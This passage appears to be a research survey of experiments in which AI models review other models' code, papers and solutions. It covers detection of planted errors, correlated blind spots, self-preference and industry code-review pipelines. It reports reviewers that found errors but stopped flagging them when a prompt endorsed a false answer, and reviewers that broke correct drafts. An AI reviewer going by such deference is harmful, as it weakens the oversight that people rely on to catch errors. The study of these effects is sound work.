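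In Song's first run, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Each saw only the document. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 64, or 42.7%.

By the formula for independent reviewers given earlier, Claude and GPT-5.4 should have matched

0.373 + 0.427 − (0.373 × 0.427) = 0.641,

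or about 96 errors. They fell 11 short because independent reviewers with these recalls would have shared only 24 errors, not 35. A second model added a good deal, but the two models partly had the same blind spots.

It's less clear that the gain came from using a different model rather than a better one. GPT-5.4 had higher recall, so replacing one of Claude's reviews with one of GPT-5.4's would raise the total even if the two models' blind spots overlapped as much as those of two Claude sessions. On the 29 documents where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and one review from each model found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points could be chance (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). GPT-5.4 also ran inside a coding agent that can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. It could therefore have read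 the answer files, although none of its findings mention them.

The headline figures also come from a favourable run. Claude's three fresh-session runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%, so the worst mixed pair still did slightly better than the best Claude pair. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the best total by only 1.3 percentage points.

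Which model reviewed better depended on the material. On tutorials, GPT-5.4, given the request, had an F1 of 42.1%, compared with 24.5% for Claude in a fresh session. Claude was slightly ahead on code, with 40.7% to 37.2%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

Repeating a review can add little, as it did in Farrag's test. The document-only reviewer found 62.4% of the missing decisions in an average review, and three reviews together found 98 of 141, or 70%. The gain was small because the reviewer found 79 decisions every time and missed 43 every time. If its misses had been independent from one review to the next, three reviews would have found about 95%. Google's five-stage review, a more elaborate procedure with the same model, detected 44.9% of all the planted defects in about nine minutes, while a single document-only review detected 50.4% in under two.

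### Errors planted in scientific papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and compared general-purpose models with two commercial review tools. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and the worst system found 30. Together, the systems found 93, whereas running the same model again found no more errors.

The seven remaining errors were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement about preregistration and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure. If the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, they would all have missed only about one error in 6,500. Several of the systems are versions of the same model, which makes shared misses more likely, but they all seem to have difficulty detecting missing text.

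Scores like these depend on which errors the researcher chooses. Litvak replaced the first set of errors with a harder one because the models found almost all of them. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to get its 71 hits, and Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were right.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also measured false alarms. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made three altered copies of each, usually with four errors per copy: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind. The copies contained 357 errors in all. Twelve systems reviewed the altered copies and a clean copy of each paper, except that one system reviewed only the astrophysics papers.

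The choice of model made the largest difference. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With gaps this wide, the effect of changing the reviewer model can easily be mistaken for an effect of independence. Instructions matter too. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), prompting for verification raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%.

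Skepthical, the researchers' own system, scored highest on the astrophysics papers, with 70.6%. It uses models from three developers and always looks up cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions scored 81.1% and Skepthical 76.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

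For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems reported in clean papers were clearly false, but in Song's experiment around 70% of findings matched no planted error. Different scoring explains at least part of the gap. Song counted every reported defect that wasn't planted as a false alarm, while Zubeldia and colleagues used models and computer checks to judge each report and set the doubtful ones aside. Reports of mathematical errors were the least reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these reports were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

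A panel of three models decided which planted errors each review had found. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions, all on one paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. This suggests that the panel credited slightly too many detections, but the pattern may not hold for the other papers.

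The systems differed noticeably in which errors they found. Skepthical found 80.0% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, and Claude Code with detailed instructions found 91.1%. The errors they found overlapped about as much as chance would predict, and two independent reviewers with those rates would together find about 98%. Skepthical's numerical module missed errors mainly because it never selected the relevant statements for checking, so a system that selects different statements may catch them. However, there were only 45 numerical errors, and most other pairs of systems overlapped more.

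### Noticing a flaw and judging it

A reviewer can also notice a flaw and misjudge its importance. For *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and added one methodological flaw to a copy of each. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder design from each pair, which was presented in both orders. They got credit only if they chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

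Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on 1,858 pairs. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for several models, so this score doesn't estimate how often it recognises a typical flaw. Human reviewers also judged some of the planted flaws harmless or debatable. The researchers estimate that 86% of the items are valid, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key.

When models were right in only one order, it was usually the one that showed the original design first. These correct answers were seldom luck, since the more capable models' explanations identified the planted flaw in more than 86% of these cases. In the other order, a model could defend the same feature it had criticised. For example, one model called excluding certain failures from a win rate a red flag in one order and an ideal solution in the other. Models also repeated the flawed design's own justification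 as evidence in its favour, or preferred that design because it described the flawed step openly. This resembles the cases in which DeepSeek noticed that a draft's answer was odd and adopted it anyway.

The models scored higher on a set of 896 hard pairs of designs when told that one design in each pair contained a flaw, and higher still when told what kind of flaw it was. They had to choose one design with or without these hints, so the gain can't come just from objecting more often. The gain suggests that the models could recognise many of the flaws but didn't check for them or gave them too little weight.

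In practice, reviewers rarely have a sound version to compare with the one they are reviewing. When Opus 5 scored each design by itself, it gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When it saw both versions together, presented in only one order, its accuracy was above 85%. A side-by-side test therefore overstates how well a model would review a single proposal.

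Detecting more errors doesn't guarantee better final answers, either. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review detected more errors than any other condition, but it also rejected 35% of correct answers and did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but improved accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. Self-review did little damage only because the writer usually ignored its bad advice. Of 18 correct answers that self-review rejected, the writer kept 15 and changed 3 to wrong ones.

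### When the reviewer knows the answer

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, came closer to testing deference by showing the same reviewers the same solutions with and without an answer to rely on. Three models wrote step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so any errors were natural. Physicists and models marked the first false step in each solution, if there was one. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had no error, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. Eight models then reviewed the solutions.

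Knowing the right answer raised the reviewers' balanced accuracy, the average of their hit rate and the share of sound solutions they passed, from 63.7% to 79.6%. But it helped them detect errors only when the final answer was wrong. The hit rate for those solutions rose by 29.9 percentage points, while the hit rate for solutions with a right answer but a false step fell by 8.3 points (confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). Comparing only the final answers, without reading the reasoning, would have given a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. Knowing the right answer also raised the share of flawed solutions in which the reviewers named the exact first false step from 26.1% to 37.9%, so it helped them much less with finding the mistake than with knowing that there was one.

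In the second part of the experiment, seven of the reviewers saw a false answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. When this answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, they flagged the solution 65.9 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they saw no answer. In 177 cases, a reviewer had found the exact first false step without seeing any answer. The reviewer passed the solution in 98 of these cases when shown the false answer, and in 2 when shown the true answer.

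These reviewers could find the errors but stopped reporting them when the prompt endorsed the conclusion. They were deferring to an answer labelled as correct, not to the draft alone, and trusting such a label is reasonable if labels are usually right. Better reviewers also deferred. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the flawed solutions when given no answer and 19.2% when given a false answer that matched the solution.

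The reviewer also flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often when a false answer contradicted them. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, it reported an error at a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the experts had found none.

### Planted and natural errors

Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Farrag also tested 11 earlier versions of real design documents, each with one defect that developers later corrected. The document-only reviewer found 4 of the 11, compared with 88.4% of the planted defects that were visible in the document. The other three setups each found 3 to 5. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the defects may not have been visible without the code.

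Planted errors can also be harder to spot than natural ones, as people found in McAleese and colleagues' data. This was partly because the natural bugs were ones a contractor had already noticed, while the inserted bugs were deliberately subtle. The difficulty of a planted error therefore depends on who plants it and how.

It is also harder to make a reliable answer key for natural errors. In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had human annotators and a pair of models mark the solutions separately. The two groups agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both identified a first false step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the disagreements. Any error that both groups missed would have been recorded in the key as sound reasoning, and such errors are probably among the hardest for a reviewer to find.

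## Experiments that vary which model writes and which reviews

With two models, either can write and either can review. Testing every combination on the same tasks can show whether a gain depends on the reviewer, the writer or the gap in ability between them.

### Two coding models in six arrangements

Xiang and colleagues varied which model wrote the draft and which reviewed it, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model ran in its developer's coding agent at a high reasoning setting. They used 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, all published after both models' training data ended. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code, and it had to return a complete program whether or not it found a fault. They then scored that program as pass or fail using hidden tests.

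| Writer | Reviewer | Passed (of 116) | Pass rate | Repairs | Spoils | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |

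Both gains on GPT-5.5's drafts are significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and so is the loss when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts. The difference between the two mixed arrangements, with 104 and 96 passes, is not significant in this sample (p = 0.14).

The raw counts partly reflect how many right and wrong drafts each model wrote, since GPT-5.5 wrote 33 wrong drafts and Claude wrote 10. Claude repaired 79% of GPT-5.5's wrong drafts and spoiled 6% of its right ones. GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of its own wrong drafts and spoiled 7% of its right ones. Each reviewer repaired 3 of Claude's 10 wrong drafts, but GPT-5.5 spoiled 12% of Claude's right drafts, while Claude spoiled 3%.

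### What the solo scores imply

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 18 points, but Claude working alone passed 106 tasks, two more than it did as a reviewer, at about half the cost. The solo run serves as a control in which Claude saw no draft, and by that measure GPT-5.5's drafts added nothing. Claude failed only 10 tasks alone, so at least 16 of its 26 repairs were on tasks it could do without a draft. The 18-point gain therefore doesn't by itself show that Claude caught errors in the drafts, though it may still have found the bugs in those programs.

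At least one of Claude's repairs fixed only the formatting. GPT-5.5 had put a solution inside code fences, the marks that set code apart from ordinary text, and the evaluator couldn't read the program until Claude removed them. Xiang and colleagues found this case by reading examples and didn't count others like it, so some of GPT-5.5's other failures may also be formatting faults. Such faults may also help explain the low solo scores in Ning and colleagues' coding experiment.

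Re-solving is a weaker explanation for the gain from GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts. A model that discards every draft and tries again should get about the same score, because new successes and new failures cancel out on average, but GPT-5.5 went from 83 passes to 98. Either it found errors in its drafts, or something else about the second run helped, such as the review instruction or the extra time. Reviewing added 29 seconds to the 38 GPT-5.5 had spent writing, and the total was still below the 86 seconds Claude took to write alone. Xiang and colleagues did not run a plain second attempt, which would show how many of the 33 failures were bad luck, or a null draft, which would show how much the instruction contributed.

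GPT-5.5 should have deferred more when it reviewed Claude's drafts. It scored 96, but returning every draft unchanged would have scored 106. Working alone, it had failed 33 tasks, and only 10 of Claude's drafts were wrong, so at least 23 of the drafts it reviewed were correct solutions to tasks it had failed. It broke 13 correct drafts in total, so it left at least 10 of those 23 correct.

Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to discard a working structure and start again, while Claude makes small repairs. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working sorted list with a heap, a different data structure, and the new program failed. However, they didn't count rewrites, and one of their examples of Claude's small repairs is listed in their own table of cases as GPT-5.5 reviewing itself. They also acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of which model goes first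 from the gap in ability. The simplest explanation is that a stronger reviewer improves the result and a weaker one makes it worse, which also happened on multiple-choice questions when Ning and colleagues swapped their models' roles.

### Reviewers that give only a verdict

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the reviewer only accepts or rejects the writer's answer, and the writer has to produce any new one. The reviewer therefore can't raise the score by substituting its own answer. It may still reach its verdict by solving the problem in its reasoning and comparing results.

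The study covered 37 open models and nine benchmarks, which ranged from mathematics and science questions to Sudoku. Lu and colleagues measured a reviewer's usefulness by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − writer's accuracy

Precision here means the share of accepted drafts that are right, whereas for lists of errors it meant the share of reported errors that are real. Suppose a writer gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a reviewer accepts 54 of the 60 right drafts and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The reviewer's precision is 54/66, or 82%, so the verifier gain is 22 points over the writer's 60%. If the reviewer accepted 28 of the wrong drafts instead, its precision would be 54/82, or 66%, and the gain would be 6 points.

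The share of correct verdicts can be more misleading than verifier gain. If a writer is right 95% of the time, a reviewer that accepts everything is also right 95% of the time, but its verifier gain is zero.

Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would rise if the writer kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer. The estimate is most accurate when each attempt has an independent chance of being right. If the writer in the example gave the same answer to a question every time, accuracy would stay at 60% despite the predicted gain of 22 points. Lu and colleagues compared the prediction with actual retries for all 144 pairings of 12 models. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

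### Self, family and stranger

The main comparisons used 21 models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For the two stronger families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, verifier gain was largest when the writer came from another family, smaller when it came from the same family, and minimal when the model reviewed its own output. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained somewhat more from self-review.

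Similarity also mattered between models from different families. Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close two models' solutions were on average. The closer the solutions were, the more wrong ones the reviewer accepted and the smaller its gain.

These comparisons don't hold the writer's accuracy constant. When a strong model reviews drafts from other families, the writers are mostly weaker, so there are more errors to reject. In self-review, every wrong draft is on a question that the reviewer has just got wrong. It may accept the draft because it can't solve the question, rather than because it favours its own style of reasoning. Models that produce similar solutions may also have similar ability, and models of similar ability tend to fail on the same questions.

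Another reason self-review helps so little, according to Lu and colleagues, is that reasoning models already check their work while writing. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". Qwen3 used them in 96% of its solutions and DeepSeek in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, but the difference is large. Xiang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Claude, which spent more than twice as long on its drafts as GPT-5.5 and gained nothing from reviewing them.

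Comparing models before and after post-training gives some further support. Post-training, which included training to reason, made the Qwen models much better at solving problems. It also made them accept more of their own wrong solutions, so they gained less from self-review. Their gain from reviewing solutions by other model families rose.

Gains were also larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A reviewer can check a completed Sudoku grid using only the rules, but checking a factual answer usually requires the same knowledge as answering the question.

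### Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other models. Researchers often test for it by asking a judge to choose between its own answer and another model's. A judge that chooses its own wrong answer over a right one may not be biased. It had already got the question wrong, so it may be choosing almost at random because it doesn't know the answer.

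Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Qwen2.5 7B gave 30.0% of its votes to its own wrong answers, which earlier studies would have counted as bias, but it gave other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more. Gemma 2 9B did prefer its own work on open-ended instructions, though the comparison reduced the measured preference from 43.5 points to 22.9. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated four earlier experiments with 16 mostly older models, and only about half of the measured effects remained statistically significant.

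A judge might also recognise its own writing style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having ten recent models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average, but nearly every judge scored some of those selections highly. After adjustment for selection quality and judge severity, the average advantage for a model's own selections was 0.003 points (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). This estimate excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

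Labels had a much clearer effect. Selections scored about 4.9 on average when the prompt called them "your own" and about 4.5 when it credited them to another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and whether the label was true made almost no difference.

Choosing story elements has no right answer, so these judges had little to go on besides the label, unlike Gong and colleagues' reviewers. For the same reason, Chae and colleagues' result can't show whether telling a reviewer that another model wrote the draft would help it find more real errors. The label may only make the reviewer more likely to object.

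Some evidence of self-preference remains for code. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used an index of undeserved credit in which 1 means no favouritism. On LiveCodeBench, the index was 1.88 for programs that the judge correctly identified as its own. It was 1.48 even when the comparison covered only text that the judge found highly predictable, so familiar wording doesn't fully explain the effect. Self-preference may therefore contribute to the errors a model misses when it reviews its own code, but the controlled studies suggest that a shared inability to solve the problem accounts for much of what earlier tests measured.

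### How often models make the same mistake

A reviewer from a different model family can still share the writer's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

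In the hypothetical pair described earlier, both models are wrong on 12 of 100 items. If they agreed at the Helm rate, they would give the same wrong answer on about seven of those items instead of four. A reviewer that solved the question and compared answers would judge those seven drafts correct. On the other five, it would disagree with the draft, but its own answer would be wrong too.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. They then simulated a judge that reviews only by re-solving the question, marking an answer right only if it matches the judge's own. It overrated weaker models because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them, and it underrated models that could answer questions it couldn't.

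Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from their accuracies if they were independent:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that choose the same answer with very different confidence count as less similar.

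Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge whether other models' free-text answers were right, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. A judge can show this bias without recognising a related model, because it will accept mistakes that it would make itself.

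Goel and colleagues also found that among 130 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, more accurate models were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a second model will be less likely to catch those that remain.

Some agreement on wrong answers occurs because almost every model is prone to choosing certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this when comparing pairs of models by using all the other models to estimate the appeal of each question's wrong answers. They tested 38 models, including some from 2026, on ten benchmarks and still found more shared wrong answers than expected.

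Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would share fewer errors. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together, which works better when the texts have patterns in common. Excess shared error, where 0 is the level expected by chance, averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the responses made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. After adjustment for meaning and accuracy, the correlation between text patterns and shared error was weak (−0.22). The compression measure might help someone shortlist reviewers, but it doesn't replace testing a particular pair.

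A faulty answer key can also make models appear to share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. On six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such questions were rare, but counts of identical mistakes are especially likely to include them.

### Why overlap can be low when agreement is high

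One recent study seems to contradict this. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a long research report, or the record of a coding agent's work, met a stated requirement, and compared the verdicts with human labels on 2,458 items. Three of the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, had similar accuracy, but their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding.

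These figures have a different denominator from those of Kim and colleagues, who took the questions that both models got wrong and measured how often their wrong answers matched. An overlap of errors usually means the number of items both models got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100% on a yes-or-no verdict, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

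A single hypothetical example can produce all of these results. Two models answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 10 wrong. Both miss 3 of the questions, and on 2 of those they choose the same wrong option.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors, as a share of all questions | 3 / 100 | 3% | 1% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 2 / 3 | 67% | 33% |
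| Both wrong when at least one is | 3 / 17 | 18% | 5% |
| CAPA, counting only chosen answers | (0.85 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) | 0.20 | 0 |

The 18% overlap is more than three times what independent mistakes would produce. The same is probably true of Peng and colleagues' figures, because at their models' approximate error rates, independent mistakes would overlap by roughly 4% on research reports and 7% on coding.

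A reviewer with this error pattern could still be useful. Working alone on the writer's 10 wrong drafts, it would reach the right answer on 7, a different wrong answer on 1, and the same wrong answer on 2. Song's two reviewers also overlapped, but together they found more planted errors than either did alone. The overlap shows how many errors another model could catch, but not how many it will catch after reading the draft.

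### Readiness to object

Two reviewers with similar ability can also differ in how much evidence they need before they object. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, 2026) gives a clear example from translation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated English shopping text into German, Claude Opus 4.5 listed the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected them. Seven models then checked the same 4,031 corrected passages for remaining errors.

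| Reviewer | Passages flagged | Change in quality score after its edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.1% | −0.30 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 5.1% | −1.86 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 6.9% | −0.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.1% | −0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.4% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.7% | −0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | +0.14 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the most passages, even though it was reviewing its own corrections. If self-preference or attachment to an earlier answer had been the main influence, it should have flagged fewer than the other models. Wang and Wu suggest that it follows the instruction to look for errors more faithfully and sometimes flags passages with no real error.

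Nobody counted the errors that remained, so we can't tell from the flag rates which reviewer was most accurate. A reviewer that flags 5% may be missing errors, or one that flags 32% may be raising false alarms. The quality score, COMET, compares a translation with a reference translation and is only indirect evidence of a reviewer's accuracy. Five of the seven reviewers lowered the score, one left it unchanged, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it slightly.

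A reviewer that flagged few passages could still do harm. If the score covers all 4,031 passages, GPT OSS 120B's edits must have lowered the scores of the passages it changed by about 36 points each on average. A loss that large suggests broken output rather than poor word choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed about six times as many passages and did no measurable harm. A reviewer's willingness to object is therefore separate from the quality of its edits, although a single score after review combines the two.

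How readily a model objects can also change with the task. In Peng and colleagues' error analysis, GPT-5.4 was strict about coding and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive than Claude and often accepted partial reasoning, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. Someone choosing a reviewer for its strictness would therefore need to test it on the kind of work it will review.

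## Evidence from reviewers at work on real code and papers

Many software teams now use AI reviewers every day. A developer or an AI agent proposes a change as a pull request, reviewers comment on it, and the team merges it into the main code or closes it. Records of this work show how often the reviewers comment, what a review costs and which comments lead to changes. They also contain clear cases of detection, in which an engineer confirms a specific bug that the reviewer reported. But real work has no complete list of its errors to check against, so an error that both writer and reviewer missed doesn't appear in the records until it causes trouble. The records also don't show what the reviewer would have concluded without seeing the draft.

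### Anthropic's reviewers

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how the company checks it. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change in a new session. On the pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. A separate review covers security, and unresolved findings from either review block the merge. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change.

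Voting can remove false alarms, but it can't recover an error that none of the first agents reported. It also works less well if the voters share a blind spot. A developer who blogs as paddo makes this criticism in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), noting that Anthropic's account mentions no reviewer from another company.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team reverted (undid) fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

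The AI reviewer is only one possible cause of the lower share. The team also relies on automated tests, human approval for risky changes, internal trials and gradual release. The models that write the code may have improved over the same months, or more of the changes may have been small and safe. The team can also turn off a faulty feature or fix it with another change, and neither counts as a revert. To isolate the reviewer's effect, the team would have to let a random sample of changes skip AI review while keeping every other check.

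More review isn't always better. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Repeated objections could mean that the reviewer kept finding old errors or raising false alarms, or that each fix added new errors. According to paddo, Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The team also turns past incidents into test cases for the reviewer, but these cover only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

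In March 2026, Anthropic launched a product modelled on its internal code reviewer. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. A review took about 20 minutes and usually cost $15 to $25. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer later said they would not have caught it.

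Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The actual false-alarm rate is probably higher, because engineers may have ignored some wrong findings without marking them.

### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI trained a version of its coding model, Codex, to review code, and runs it on every pull request in the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. The writer and reviewer share an underlying model, so these figures show that review in a fresh session can produce comments that people act on.

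They don't show how many errors it missed, and OpenAI deliberately accepted some misses to avoid false alarms. The reviewer should report a finding only when its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug takes 60 minutes to fix later, checking a finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A finding is then worth reporting only if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. A reviewer tuned to that threshold will leave out some possible errors, so a missing report isn't evidence that it deferred to the draft.

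Trębacz and colleagues also tested recall on known bugs while varying how much reasoning the reviewer could do. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs even when it used a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. But it found fewer in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and reducing its reasoning lowered recall more on Codex's code. This could be because the writer and reviewer share weaknesses, or because the Codex bugs in the test were harder to find. The known bugs came from an earlier review model's comments that people had confirmed, so the test left out any bugs that model had missed.

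A code change doesn't always mean that a person agreed with the comment, either. Code authors at OpenAI often used Codex to make the changes. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that on the Claude Code team, an agent may fix a reported issue before the author returns to the pull request. In such cases the writing agent may be deferring to the reviewer, and a false alarm can count as a success in the acceptance figures.

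### Comments on public repositories

Public projects have acted on a smaller share of AI comments. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied review tools on the code-hosting site GitHub, most of them built on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. They used newer models to judge whether each comment was specific and actionable and whether later changes addressed it. The table covers the four tools with enough data, along with human comments on the same projects.

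| Reviewer | Comments | No specific point | Specific, but not clearly addressed | Addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 40.4% | 55.4% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 19.7% | 79.4% | 0.9% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | 713 | 22.9% | 57.9% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 5.9% | 87.6% | 6.5% |
| People | 1,166 | 19.6% | 20.5% | 60.0% |

The first two tools comment on whole files and the other two on particular lines, which probably makes their comments easier to act on.

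The gap was still large in a later and much bigger sample. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, with data up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. Of the reviews started by an agent, 85% to 87% ended after its first comment, with no reply.

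Some of the other 83.4% of AI suggestions may have been correct. A developer may ignore a correct suggestion because it is trivial, the deadline is close, or no one requires a reply to a bot. A human reviewer can often withhold approval, which gives the author a reason to respond whether or not the comment is right. Adoption therefore depends on a suggestion's correctness and usefulness and on the reviewer's authority.

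These repositories also contain little evidence about one model reviewing another. An agent reviewed code from an agent's account in only 928 of the conversations (0.3%), and in 872 of those it was reviewing its own code, which leaves 56 cross-agent reviews. The true number is probably higher, because Zhong and colleagues classified code by the account that opened the pull request, so AI-written code that a person submitted counts as human-written.

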